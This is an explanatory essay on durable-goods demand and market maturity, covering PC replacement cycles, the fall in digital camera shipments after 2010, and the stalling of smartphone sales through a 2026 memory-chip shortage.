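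Bringing out a better version is another way to sell to existing owners. In *Upgrades, Tradeins, and Buybacks* (1998), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied how a monopolist should price a new version. Say a new version of a program is worth $100 to new customers, but owners of the old version would pay only $30 to upgrade. If the company charges everyone $100, no owner upgrades, but if it charges everyone $30, it earns $70 less from each new customer. If it can check who owns the old version, it can charge new customers $100 and owners $30.

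If owners can easily resell the old product, as with textbooks, the company may instead want to buy back used copies so they don't compete with the new edition. Trade-in offers can have some of the same effect. They lower the cost of upgrading (P − R in the upgrade rule) without lowering the price for first-time buyers.

### Buyers who wait

Some people postpone a purchase because they very much want the next improvement. Gowrisankaran and Rysman (2012), in *Dynamics of Consumer Demand for New Durable Goods*, studied this in the market for digital camcorders, which were quickly getting cheaper and better. Using data on camcorder prices, sales and features, they estimated a model in which buyers differ in their tastes, form expectations about future products and prices, and may buy again later.

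They measured buyers' response to price with the price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. For a temporary change in the price of all camcorders, the elasticity was about 25 per cent smaller over one year than over one month. If a temporary price rise reduced sales by 100 in the first month, for instance, we would expect manufacturers to regain about 25 of those sales within the year from people who had delayed buying.

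A model that leaves out buyers' waiting can therefore give misleading estimates of demand. In *What difference does dynamics make?*, Lou, Prentice and Yin (2012) applied models with and without waiting to American sales of digital cameras. They report that a standard model without waiting tends to give implausible results for products that improve fast and fall in price.

Camcorder buyers waited because they expected next year's model to offer more for less money, which is the opposite of what happens when a product matures. Waiting should delay their purchases, whereas maturity eliminates some sales permanently.

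### Personal computers after clock speeds stopped rising

It is hard to tell whether personal computers (PCs) became good enough or stopped improving as fast. Christensen and Raynor recalled that in 1983 typists often had to pause while the processor, an Intel 286, caught up. Twenty years later, they wrote that processors offered "much more speed than mainstream customers can use".

Soon afterwards, clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, stopped rising. Intel's fastest desktop chips reached 3.8 gigahertz, or 3.8 billion cycles a second, in late 2004. Faster chips drew too much power and ran too hot, and Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. Manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip instead, which speeds up only software that can divide its work among them.

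Chips still got faster in other ways, but less quickly. In their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that the performance of a single processor grew by about 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003, 23 per cent from 2003 to 2011, 12 per cent from 2011 to 2015, and 3.5 per cent after that.

A longer replacement cycle is not enough to show that PCs had become good enough, because owners also wait longer when new PCs improve more slowly. Suppose an owner always buys a new PC when it would be twice as fast as her old one. If PCs get 52 per cent faster each year, she buys one every 1.7 years. At 23 per cent she waits 3.3 years, at 12 per cent about six, and at 3.5 per cent about twenty. Her replacement cycle becomes more than ten times as long, even though she wants speed as much as ever.

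Total PC sales also don't show how becoming good enough affects demand. The research firm Gartner estimates that manufacturers shipped roughly 190 million PCs in 2004 and 350 million in 2011, so sales nearly doubled after clock speeds stalled, but many of the buyers were getting their first PC or first laptop. Sales then fell, but Christensen, Raynor and McDonald argue that the iPhone grew by replacing the laptop as the main way to go online. If they're right, part of the fall came from people using phones instead.

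The best evidence comes from what people bought when faster and slower machines were on sale together. From 2007, millions of people bought netbooks, which were small, cheap laptops with slow processors. For what these buyers planned to do with a netbook, an ordinary laptop's extra speed wasn't worth its price. People who played demanding games kept paying hundreds of dollars for faster graphics chips. So PCs were good enough for email and word processing but not for demanding games. Progress in processors had also slowed.

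The two explanations also overlap. When progress slows, the next improvement costs more, and a buyer who would have paid $100 for a faster PC may refuse to pay $500. Her PC is now good enough by the definition, although she values speed as much as before. An engineering breakthrough that makes improvement cheap will bring back buyers who stopped because of the price, but not those who have no use for more speed.

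### Thresholds can rise

Buyers' needs also change, partly in response to better products. King and Baatartogtokh's experts pointed out that the data rates of local computer networks rose quickly, but customers kept finding ways to use the extra capacity. When Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984, its processor was more powerful than a typist needed, but the extra power ran a graphical display that made the computer usable for beginners.

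New software can make an old machine inadequate even if its owner does nothing new with it. Microsoft ended standard free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and Windows 11 doesn't officially run on most PCs with processors from before about 2018. An owner of one of these PCs who only wrote letters and read email had to buy a new PC, pay for extended support, change operating systems or go without security updates.

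Software can also keep the threshold for "good enough" low. *Marginal Gains or Meaningful Progress?* (Wickramatunga, Nagahawatta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31 videos that three popular YouTube smartphone reviewers published between 2021 and 2025. One reviewer couldn't find a way to use a new chip's extra power in his daily life. Another explained that developers make most mobile games to run on $100 phones, so few games benefit from a faster phone. Developers want as many customers as possible, so they write for the phones people already own. Faster chips may therefore bring little benefit until enough people have them.

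The reviewers' complaints are weaker evidence of what ordinary owners think, because reviewers test each new model soon after the last, while most people compare a new phone with one several years old. Improvements that look trivial from one year to the next can be worth paying for when a buyer gets four years of them at once.

Other people's habits can raise the threshold too. In 2020, the pandemic moved work and school into the home, and families that had shared one old laptop needed several that could handle video calls. Many of those families would probably have said in 2019 that their computer was good enough. Annual PC shipments rose by about 30 per cent between 2019 and 2021, according to the research firm IDC.

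## Why did digital camera sales collapse after 2010?

Japanese manufacturers shipped 93 per cent fewer digital cameras in 2024 than in 2010, mainly because people had started taking pictures with their phones. Market saturation and longer replacement cycles probably contributed, but they can't account for a fall anywhere near this large.

### What the figures count

Most figures on camera sales come from the Camera & Imaging Products Association (CIPA), the Japanese camera makers' trade association, whose records begin in 1999. CIPA counts the cameras its members ship to shops and distributors worldwide. Shops may sell a camera months after it arrives, so shipments only approximate sales.

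CIPA's members include Canon, Nikon, Sony, Fujifilm and Panasonic. Pageau's *CIPA* (2026) lists Leica, GoPro and the Chinese company Insta360 among the makers that the organization leaves out. Samsung, which sold many compact cameras around 2010, is also missing from the list of contributing companies in Statista's *CIPA companies' shipments of digital still cameras worldwide from 1999 to 2023*. Samsung later stopped making cameras, so including its shipments would make the fall larger.

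The gaps in CIPA's data matter more for cheap compacts today, because CIPA no longer counts Kodak cameras. Kodak led sales of fixed-lens cameras in Japan in the first half of 2025, with 21.7 per cent of the market, according to Digital Camera World's *Kodak tops compact camera charts, Canon reigns for DSLR sales*. But even if CIPA missed half of the compacts shipped worldwide in 2025, the total would be about 5 million, less than 5 per cent of the 2010 figure.

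### The switch from film

Before phones replaced digital cameras, digital cameras had replaced film cameras. Most of the film cameras still worked, but people switched because each extra digital picture was free and they could see it at once.

Early digital cameras improved so fast that each model soon looked out of date. *The Effects of Product Ageing on Demand* (Lou, Prentice and Yin, 2008) uses data covering more than 80 per cent of the American market from January 2003 to May 2006. Sales rose from just under 300,000 cameras in January 2003 to about 590,000 in January 2006. Over the full period of the data, the average price fell from about $360 to $250, the average resolution roughly doubled, and the average compact shrank to less than half its original volume. Few models sold well for more than two years.

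Buyers therefore had good reason to wait. *A Micromodel of New Product Adoption with Heterogeneous and Forward-Looking Consumers* (Song and Chintagunta, 2003) models American sales from 1996 to 1999, when the industry was new. Its data were consistent with buyers who differed in taste and price sensitivity, and who delayed buying because they expected cheaper and better cameras. *Product innovation and adoption in market equilibrium* (Carranza, 2010) also assumes that buyers time their purchases, and adds manufacturers that choose which features to offer. Its simulations for 1998 to 2001 imply that more competition would not have produced better cameras on average.

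These studies suggest that cameras were not yet good enough for most buyers. Lou and colleagues found that people valued higher resolution and longer zooms, and would pay less for a model the longer it had been on sale, even if its features hadn't changed.

The studies can't explain why sales later fell, because their data end before smartphones became common. Their method would also need to change to study the fall. In the model used by Lou and colleagues, a household buys either one camera or none, and the average value of buying none is fixed at zero. A good phone camera makes buying none more attractive, so the model would have to let that value rise.

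### The peak and the fall

CIPA's members shipped 100 million digital cameras in a year for the first time in 2007. Shipments fell during the 2009 recession, then reached a record 121.46 million in 2010. CIPA forecast 131 million for 2011, as the trade publication DI Reporter recorded at the time.

Instead, shipments fell to about 115 million in 2011. CIPA blamed the earthquake and tsunami in Japan and the floods in Thailand, according to the trade site Inside Imaging. The disasters disrupted production, but they were probably not the main cause, because shipments kept falling, to 98.1 million in 2012 and 62.8 million in 2013.

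The table separates cameras with built-in lenses, most of them pocket-sized compacts, from cameras with interchangeable lenses, which hobbyists and professionals use. The interchangeable-lens figures up to 2022 come from NikonRumors' *CIPA December numbers* (2023), and most of the recent totals come from PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026). Some of the other figures are differences between these two sets of figures.

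| Year | Built-in lens (millions) | Interchangeable lens (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 108.6 | 12.9 | 121.5 |
| 2011 | about 100 | 15.7 | about 115 |
| 2012 | 77.9 | 20.2 | 98.1 |
| 2013 | 45.7 | 17.1 | 62.8 |
| 2014 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 43.4 |
| 2017 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 25.0 |
| 2019 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 15.2 |
| 2022 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| 2023 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 2025 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.4 |

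(Published totals differ slightly. Statista has 7.72 million for 2023 and PetaPixel 7.87 million. PetaPixel's total for 2024 is 8.37 million, but the figures for each type of camera add up to nearly 8.5 million.)

Built-in-lens cameras account for about 95 per cent of the fall in digital camera shipments between 2010 and 2025. Their shipments dropped by 98 per cent from 2010 to 2023. Shipments of interchangeable-lens cameras peaked in 2012 and had fallen by about 65 per cent by 2025.

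From 2010 to 2012, shipments of built-in-lens cameras fell by more than a quarter, while shipments of interchangeable-lens cameras rose by more than half. A recession or a general loss of interest in photography would probably have reduced both, so something was drawing buyers away from built-in-lens cameras in particular.

### Could saturation or slower replacement explain it?

Suppose first that saturation was the whole explanation. In the renewal model, sales then settle at the renewal level, which is 4D/A times the peak in first purchases, where D is the deployment time and A the average life of a camera. In 2024, shipments were 6.9 per cent of the peak, so

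4D / A = 0.069, or A = 58 × D.

With a D of one year, digital cameras would have spread from 12 to 88 per cent of their eventual owners in about four years, and each would have to last 58 years. With a D of two years, each would have to last 116. (The formula leaves out replacements at the time of the peak, but owners of cameras this durable would hardly need any.)

Replacement cycles may well have lengthened as yearly improvements became smaller, but not by enough to explain the collapse either. CIPA's members shipped more than 425 million cameras from 2007 to 2010, so 300 million seems a cautious estimate of the number in use in 2010. To keep that many in use with 8.37 million new cameras a year, owners would have to keep each one for about 36 years.

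Sales can also dip below the renewal level after a boom, as Le Bihan and colleagues showed, but then a wave of replacements should follow. If cameras typically lasted five to seven years, replacements for those from the boom of 2007 to 2010 should have come between about 2012 and 2017, but shipments fell from 98 million to 25 million in those years. If cameras lasted ten to fifteen years, the wave should have begun in the late 2010s or early 2020s, but the only sustained rise since then added fewer than 2 million cameras a year.

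If some cameras lasted three years and others twenty, there would be no clear wave of replacements. But then sales should have settled fairly quickly near the renewal level, and that level would again be this low only if cameras lasted for decades.

The number of digital cameras in use must therefore have shrunk. CIPA's members shipped at most about 140 million cameras in the ten years from 2016 to 2025, a third of what they shipped in the four years to 2010. Many of the older cameras still exist, but those that are no longer used are not part of the installed base.

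The test is less decisive for interchangeable-lens cameras. Their shipments in 2025 were 35 per cent of the 2012 peak, which requires A to be between 11 and 12 times D. If D is one year, a camera would have to last about 12 years, which a well-made one might. If D is two years, it would have to last about 23, which is less plausible. Shipments have also been fairly steady since 2020, at between 5 and 7 million a year, as we would expect if most sales were replacements. Saturation and slower replacement could explain much of the fall in this smaller part of the market, although phones probably also took some of its less committed buyers.

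### The phone became good enough

Japan's economy ministry blames smartphones for the decline. Its chart, reproduced in PetaPixel's *Japanese Government Says the Digital Camera Industry Is In Recovery* (2026), shows the country's camera production falling from about 2008 as smartphone ownership rose. The chart alone is weak evidence, because many other things also rose while camera production fell, and production in Japan also drops when a company moves a factory abroad.

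The timing of improvements in phone cameras is more informative. The average resolution of smartphones on sale rose from 2.4 megapixels in 2007 to 9 in 2015, according to Deloitte's *Photo sharing*. The compact cameras in the study by Lou and colleagues averaged 4.2 megapixels between 2003 and 2006, so the average smartphone had a lower resolution than those cameras in 2007 and about twice their resolution by 2015.

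Resolution is only one part of image quality. Phones had small sensors, which do badly in dim light, and most couldn't zoom without losing detail. According to PetaPixel, phone pictures became acceptable to typical consumers in about 2013. Camera shipments fell by more than 35 million that year, the largest annual drop. PetaPixel's date is a judgement made in hindsight, but the resolution figures are consistent with it.

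Phones also had advantages unrelated to image quality. People already carried them and could send a picture to a friend seconds after taking it, whereas with most compact cameras they first had to copy the picture to a computer. Deloitte cites the growing number of sharing tools as a core reason for the rise in photos shared online.

For someone who already owned a phone, its camera cost nothing extra. Suppose a compact camera costs $200 and lasts five years, or $40 a year. In 2007, a buyer values a year of the compact's pictures at $100 and a year of her phone's pictures at $30. The compact adds $70 a year, so she buys it. By 2013, the newest compact takes better pictures, worth $120 a year to her, but her phone's pictures are now worth $100. The compact adds only $20 a year, less than the $40 it costs, so she doesn't buy one.

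In this example, the phone's camera became good enough that the buyer did not buy a compact camera, even though compact cameras had improved. The camera had become a feature of the phone, as an AI chatbot can become a feature of a search engine.

By about 2017, people were taking 85 per cent of all pictures on smartphones, according to an InfoTrends estimate reported by Statista. If compact sales had collapsed because people were content with the compacts they already owned, they would have gone on taking pictures with them.

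Meanwhile, dedicated cameras kept improving. Most manufacturers moved from digital single-lens reflex cameras (DSLRs), which use a mirror to show the photographer the view through the lens, to mirrorless cameras, which show it on an electronic screen. Many photographers bought mirrorless cameras because neither a phone nor an older camera was good enough for them. In 2022, shipments of mirrorless cameras rose by 31 per cent and their total value by 61 per cent, according to NikonRumors.

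### More photographs, fewer cameras

While camera shipments collapsed, the number of photographs kept rising.

| Year | Photographs taken | Source of estimate | Share taken on smartphones | Digital cameras shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 350 billion | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | – | 121.5 million |
| 2017 | 1.2 trillion | InfoTrends | 85% | 25.0 million |
| 2024 | 1.9 trillion | Photutorial | 94% | 8.4 million |
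| 2025 | 2.1 trillion | Photutorial | – | 9.4 million |

The figures from Photutorial, a photography website, appear in PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025).

The estimates are rough. The same article reports that the average American takes 20 pictures a day. With about 340 million Americans, that would be 2.5 trillion a year, more than Photutorial's figure for the whole world.

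Estimates of photographs shared are also hard to reconcile with the table. Evans estimated that people would share at least 2 trillion in 2015, and Deloitte's forecast for 2016 works out at about 2.5 trillion. InfoTrends estimated that people *took* only 1.2 trillion in 2017. People can share one picture several times, which may explain part of the difference, but estimates from different firms can't safely be combined into one series. All the estimates indicate that people take several times as many pictures as in 2010.

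The table also gives a rough idea of how much people still use other cameras. If people took 85 per cent of 1.2 trillion pictures with smartphones in 2017, they took 180 billion with other devices. In 2024, they took about 114 billion with other devices. In 2010, they took at most 350 billion, the total for all devices. Pictures taken without a smartphone therefore fell by at most about two thirds between 2010 and 2024, while camera shipments fell by 93 per cent.

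If these estimates are roughly right, use of dedicated cameras fell much less than sales. People who gave up cameras had probably taken fewer pictures with them than people who kept using them, and some of those who kept using them probably still have old ones. Both would make shipments a poor measure of camera use.

### Fewer cameras at higher prices

Revenue from built-in-lens cameras fell less than shipments. In 2025, makers shipped 2.24 per cent as many of these cameras as in 2010, but the shipments were worth 13.3 per cent as much in yen, according to Digital Camera World's *The compact camera came back from the dead*. The average value of a shipped camera therefore rose about sixfold, from roughly ¥10,500 to ¥62,000.

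Some of the increase reflects a weaker yen. In dollars, the average price rose from about $120 to $400, probably mostly because phones replaced the cheapest cameras first. Imagine a shop that sells nine cameras at $80 and one at $480, for an average of $120. If the nine buyers of cheap cameras switch to phones, the average rises to $480, although no camera has become more expensive. The shop now sells 90 per cent fewer cameras, and its revenue has fallen by 60 per cent.

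The same thing happened across the whole market as interchangeable-lens cameras, which cost more, became a larger share of shipments. But the average mirrorless camera has not become steadily more expensive, and was worth about ¥129,000 in 2022 and ¥110,000 in 2025. In 2025, shipments of mirrorless cameras rose by 12.5 per cent but their value rose by only 3.4 per cent, according to Canon News' *CIPA big comeback for compact cameras in 2025*.

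In the first half of 2026 the pattern reversed: sales of mirrorless cameras fell by about 2 per cent in number but rose by about 6 per cent in value. Fstoppers' *CIPA's First-Half 2026 Numbers Show a Market Trading Growth for Higher Prices* describes this as buyers spending more on each camera. Buyers may have been choosing better models, but many models had also become more expensive. Photo Rumors' *Is the digital camera industry really recovering?* (2026) attributes recent price rises to American tariffs, a shortage of memory chips and geopolitical instability.

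Fstoppers also suggests that photographers are replacing their cameras less often and buying lenses instead. Its evidence is that makers shipped 1.56 lenses for every interchangeable-lens camera in that half-year, up from 1.49 a year earlier. But the ratio was about 1.7 in 2010 and 1.8 in 2021, so we can't infer much about replacement cycles from one small increase.

### The revival since 2023

Shipments rose in both 2024 and 2025, their first consecutive annual increases in nearly twenty years. Shipments of built-in-lens cameras grew fastest, from 1.7 million in 2023 to 2.4 million in 2025. Interchangeable-lens cameras added more units, about a million, and all of that growth was in mirrorless models.

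The revival stalled in 2026. Shipments in the first half were 4.36 million, compared with 4.34 million a year earlier, but from May each month's shipments were lower than in the same month of the previous year. Shipments for the first ten months totalled 7.23 million, down 6.7 per cent, although their value fell by only 0.5 per cent.

Japan's economy ministry thinks the recovery is partly due to young people who want cameras for social media and video. Canon similarly credits new users, especially young ones, and new models for the growth in interchangeable-lens cameras, according to Photo Rumors' *Canon FY2025 financial results are out*. If they are right, many of the buyers are new, so the revival is not the missing wave of replacement purchases.

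Young people may be buying expensive compacts because they want better pictures than a phone takes. But Kodak leads the Japanese market with models that include one for $100, and it seems unlikely that many people buy that camera for better image quality. They may like the look of its pictures, want to take photographs without using their phone, or be following a fashion.

Supply also affected the figures. In 2025, manufacturers made 2.32 million built-in-lens cameras but shipped 2.44 million by drawing on stock, and popular models were still often sold out. Demand was therefore probably higher than shipments. Some of the growth may also have come from manufacturers filling a backlog of orders.

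The slowdown in 2026 doesn't show which explanation is right. Growth in built-in-lens cameras fell from 29.9 per cent in January to April to 3.6 per cent in May to October, which could mean that a fashion is passing. But Stout, in *CIPA October 2026*, calculates that China accounts for about 97 per cent of the net fall in total shipments in the first ten months. Consumer spending there is weak, and Chinese companies such as DJI and Insta360, whose cameras CIPA doesn't count, may be taking sales from Japanese companies. By October, shipments outside China were down too, by about 13.5 per cent. CIPA also added another company, Kenko Tokina, to its camera figures for 2026, so the like-for-like fall is somewhat larger than the published one.

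## Why did smartphone sales stop growing?

Smartphone sales stopped growing because most people who wanted a smartphone already had one, and owners were taking longer to replace theirs. Unlike camera owners, they didn't switch to a different product, and the number of smartphones in use kept rising after yearly sales peaked.

### Sales and users

Counterpoint Research (2023) reports that smartphone shipments peaked at 1,566 million in 2017, while the price comparison site Uswitch puts the peak at about the same level in 2018.

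| Year | Smartphones shipped (millions) | Subscriptions (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 122 | 0.3 |
| 2008 | 139 | 0.4 |
| 2009 | 166 | 0.6 |
| 2010 | 286 | 0.8 |
| 2011 | 521 | 1.2 |
| 2012 | 741 | 1.6 |
| 2013 | 1,049 | 2.1 |
| 2014 | 1,318 | 2.8 |
| 2015 | 1,462 | 3.5 |
| 2016 | 1,519 | 4.2 |
| 2017 | 1,566 | 4.8 |
| 2018 | 1,505 | 5.3 |
| 2019 | 1,479 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 1,331 | 6.1 |
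| 2021 | 1,391 | 6.4 |
| 2022 | 1,225 | 6.5 |
| 2023 | 1,171 | – |
| 2024 | 1,236 | – |
| 2025 | about 1,270 | – |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 1,090 | – |

The shipment figures for 2011 to 2023 come from Counterpoint Research. Those for 2007 to 2010 and for 2024 come from an unsourced table on a University of North Dakota website, and the last two are from IDC. Totals differ between firms. IDC's *Apple tops Samsung in the fourth quarter* (2017) gives 1.47 billion for 2016, about 50 million fewer than Counterpoint Research, so small changes between years with different sources are weak evidence that shipments changed.

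The last column follows the logistic curve that Le Bihan and colleagues fitted to smartphone subscriptions. It agrees well with Uswitch's figures of almost 6.3 billion smartphones in 2021 and more than 6.5 billion at the end of 2022. Uswitch is probably counting subscriptions too. The world has about 8 billion people, and Uswitch puts ownership below 70 per cent in both China and India, so its 6.5 billion must include many people twice.

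Between 2017 and 2022, smartphone shipments fell by 22 per cent while subscriptions rose by more than a third. Seven years after their peak, smartphone shipments were down 21 per cent and camera shipments were down 79 per cent. For shipments of 1.2 billion a year to sustain 6.5 billion phones in use, each phone would have to last a little over five years. The equivalent figure for cameras is about 36 years. Five years is plausible for a phone, especially as 6.5 billion is too high a count of phones in use.

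Much of the levelling off came from a fall in first purchases. On the fitted curve, annual first purchases fell by about 500 million between their peak in 2015 and 2022, roughly twice the fall in total annual shipments. Replacement sales must therefore have grown, but not by enough to offset this. The estimate is rough because some new users start with a second-hand phone.

### How long people keep their phones

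Owners did not replace their phones often enough for replacement sales to fill the gap. TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Replacement Rate / Cycle Forecast by 88 Countries* puts the world replacement rate at 23.7 per cent in 2024. If that is the share of phones that owners replace in a year, they keep a phone for about 4.2 years on average.

The same firm estimates that sales to users, not shipments to shops, were 1.17 billion in 2025, up 0.7 per cent (TechInsights' *Global Handset Smartphone Feature Phone Sales Forecast for 88 Countries* (2026)), so sales in 2024 were about 1.16 billion. If nearly all of those were replacements, people were using about 4.9 billion phones. If they had replaced them every three years, they would have bought more than 1.6 billion a year, which is above the record.

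The longest series on replacement comes from Consumer Intelligence Research Partners (CIRP), which surveys people in the United States who have just bought an iPhone and asks how long they had their previous phone. The first three rows of the table are from Levin and Lowitz (2025), in *New iPhone Buyers Upgrade From Even Older Phones*, and the last is from Levin and Lowitz (2026), in *What Can Make Increasingly Longer iPhone Holders Upgrade Faster?*

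| Period | Kept the old phone two years or less | Kept it three years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2020 | 41% | 24% |
| Year to September 2024 | – | 32% |
| Year to September 2025 | 29% | 42% |
| As of the June 2026 quarter | about 33% | 39% |

The rise since 2020 probably exaggerates the trend. According to CIRP's *iPhone Retirements Coming in at Slightly Younger Ages*, the holding period has risen steadily since 2014 except in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted the pattern. People upgraded more often in those years, which the first row of the table partly covers.

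The slight reversal in 2026 may be noise, or owners may have upgraded early to avoid price rises. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 7.4% in Q2 2026 as the Memory Crisis* (2026) attributes Apple's record second-quarter shipments partly to fear of price rises.

CIRP's method also understates how long a typical owner keeps a phone, because people who upgrade frequently make up a larger share of buyers than of owners. Suppose one person replaces her phone every year and another every five years. Over five years they buy six phones, and five of them replace a phone that is only a year old. A survey of buyers would suggest that keeping a phone for five years is rare, although half of these owners do it.

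Surveys of phones in use avoid this problem, but they measure how old phones are now, not how long they last. iDrop News' *The Three-Year Itch* cites a UBS survey in which the average iPhone in use in the United States was about 35 months old. If sales were steady and every phone stayed in use for the same time, the average phone would be halfway through its life, so 35 months would imply a life of nearly six years. Many of those phones will have had more than one owner.

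In 2024, Bank of America found that 73 per cent of iPhone users had a model from the iPhone 13 family, released in September 2021, or an older one. Fortune (2024) took this as a sign of how long ago people had bought their phones. But Apple was still selling the iPhone 13 in 2024, so some owners had bought theirs that year.

Some evidence suggests that people are starting to replace their phones sooner. YouGov asked Americans who were likely to buy a smartphone how long they expected to keep it. The share who said one to two years rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2025, and the share who said more than five years fell from 16 to 8 per cent. But these are intentions, and people may keep their phones longer than they expect. CIRP found that actual iPhone buyers were keeping their phones longer by 2025. The share of adults who thought they would buy a phone in the coming year also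 rose, from 36 to 45 per cent, but YouGov ran the first survey in February and the second in November, just before the holiday sales.

### Why owners wait longer

The most common explanation is that each new phone is less of an improvement than new phones used to be. The best evidence for this is that iPhone owners upgraded faster when one model was a large improvement. Pressman (2016), in *iPhone Owners Saving Money Instead of Upgrading*, reports that upgrades sped up in 2014 and 2015, when Apple released the iPhone 6 line with much larger screens, and then slowed down. By 2016 owners were waiting three months longer to upgrade than in 2013. Part of the slowdown was inevitable, because people who had rushed to buy an iPhone 6 still had fairly new phones, but the earlier acceleration is harder to explain without the larger screens.

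CIRP's surveys also support this explanation. Levin and Lowitz report that iPhone buyers replace a phone because it no longer works well, not to get a new feature. The usual problems are the battery, the display and processor speed. According to AppleWorld.Today's *Are Fast Upgraders Renting Their iPhones or Breaking Them?* (2026), this is especially true of people who have kept their phone for a long time.

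One reviewer studied by Wickramatunga and colleagues pointed out that a new Galaxy S24 Ultra cost $800 when its successor cost $1,300. A buyer who thinks the two are nearly the same has little reason to pay the extra $500, and an owner of the older phone has even less reason to replace it.

If owners wait until a phone fails, durability determines how long they wait. A better battery could add a year to the replacement cycle of someone who keeps a phone until the battery no longer lasts the day, but it would have made little difference to someone who upgraded every two years for new features. Durability therefore delays replacement more when new models offer smaller improvements. CIRP's surveys show that wear matters to buyers, but they don't show whether phones now wear out more slowly than they did in 2014.

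Higher prices are a weaker explanation for why sales levelled off in the late 2010s. I-Connect007's *Flat Smartphone Growth Projected for 2016 as Mature Markets Veer into Declines* reports that IDC estimated the average price of an Android phone at $217 in 2016, the same as the year before, and expected it to fall to $190 by 2020. Android phones made up more than four fifths of the market. The prices of the most expensive phones did rise, and Apple charged $999 for the iPhone X in 2017, so prices may have mattered more to the American iPhone owners whom CIRP surveys.

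The end of carrier subsidies probably contributed to slower phone replacement in the United States for a few years. Under the old contracts, a customer typically paid $200 for a $650 phone and the carrier recovered the rest through her monthly bill. If she kept the phone after the two-year contract ended, her bill usually stayed the same, so she saved nothing by waiting. The large American carriers dropped these contracts between 2013 and early 2016. Customers then paid for the phone in separate instalments, about $27 a month over two years for a $650 phone, and their bills fell when they finished. This fits the longer waits that CIRP found in 2016, but it can't explain why replacement cycles were still getting longer nearly ten years later, and it can't explain much in countries such as India, where most people had always paid full price.

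The effect of longer software support is also hard to separate from other causes. In 2023, CIRP found that 29 per cent of American iPhone owners had kept their last phone for three years or more, compared with 21 per cent of Android owners, according to AppleInsider. At the time, Apple updated its phones for longer than most Android manufacturers did, but iPhones also cost more, which is another reason to keep them. Google and Samsung promised seven years of updates for their best phones only in late 2023 and early 2024, too recently to have had much effect.

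Second-hand sales can reduce sales of new phones without lengthening anyone's replacement cycle. A good resale price may lead the first owner to replace her phone sooner, which CIRP would record as a shorter cycle. But the person who buys her old phone doesn't buy a new one, and IDC's shipment figures exclude refurbished phones. Le Bihan and colleagues found that new and second-hand sales together are consistent with a constant phone life. This suggests that the effect is large, though their data are too rough to confirm it.

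Smaller improvements therefore have the best separate evidence before 2026. For prices, the best evidence comes from 2026 itself.

### The memory shortage of 2026

On 2 December, IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by 14 per cent in 2026, to about 1.09 billion, and by another 12.6 per cent in 2027, to 953 million. It expected the average price to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026, to $586 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). In August, IDC had expected 2026 shipments to fall by 16.7 per cent, to just over 1 billion, and the price to rise by 27.6 per cent, to $581. Much of the fall has already happened. Third-quarter shipments fell by 22 per cent, to 255.3 million, the largest fall on record for any quarter, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

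Smartphone sales stopped growing mainly because of a shortage of memory chips. Phones need DRAM, which holds the data a phone is working on, and NAND, which stores apps and photographs. AI data centres need both, along with high-bandwidth memory, a kind of DRAM that sits next to AI processors. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) explains that the three largest memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, moved production towards this more profitable memory, using silicon wafers that could otherwise have gone into phone memory.

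Total memory production has not fallen. IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by 16 per cent in 2026 and NAND supply by 17 per cent, both slower than usual. But Counterpoint Research's *2026 Smartphone Shipments to Post Worst Annual Decline on Record* (2026) forecast that the supply of LPDDR4, an older type of memory common in cheap phones, would fall by more than 40 per cent.

IDC and Counterpoint Research both name AI as the primary cause of the fall in phone shipments, but neither estimates how many phones manufacturers would have shipped without AI. IDC says long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. That figure doesn't measure how much of the shortage AI caused, and some of the supply agreements may not be for AI.

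There were smaller causes too. IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) reports that the war between the United States and Iran raised the cost of oil and transport. It also reports that some buyers bought phones in late 2025 instead of in 2026 to avoid expected price rises.

The shortage hit cheap phones hardest because memory is a larger share of their cost. Suppose the parts for a cheap phone cost $60, including $20 for memory, and the parts for an expensive one cost $500, including $60 for memory. If the price of memory quadruples, the total cost of parts doubles to $120 for the cheap phone but rises only 36 per cent, to $680, for the expensive one. The actual figures were similar. By the second quarter of 2026, memory cost nearly four times as much as a year earlier and made up more than 65 per cent of the cost of parts for the cheapest phones.

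Phone prices rose sharply while sales fell, which is what happens when supply shrinks. If the market had matured and buyers had lost interest in better phones, manufacturers would have had to cut prices to sell them. In the second quarter, Apple's shipments also rose by 14.9 per cent, while shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60 per cent. We would expect maturity to hurt expensive phones most, since they sell on improvements.

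Saturation is also a poor explanation. In May, IDC forecast a fall of 23 per cent in the Middle East and Africa but only 6.3 per cent in North America, where a much larger share of people already have a smartphone.

IDC's forecast for 2027 shows the same split. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Shipments of all other phones would rise from about 734 million to 773 million. Some of these will be phones that used to cost $180 and now cost $220, but the forecast shows no sign of a collapse in demand for better phones.

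IDC reports that many owners are keeping their phones longer because of the higher prices. This is the best evidence that price affects replacement cycles, because prices rose for a reason unrelated to what buyers wanted. It also shows that many old phones were good enough to keep once a new one cost $130 more on average. But it doesn't show that these owners valued improvements less than they did in 2025. If memory becomes cheap again, many of them may make the purchases they put off. IDC doesn't expect relief before the second half of 2028.

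### Revenue and use after the peak

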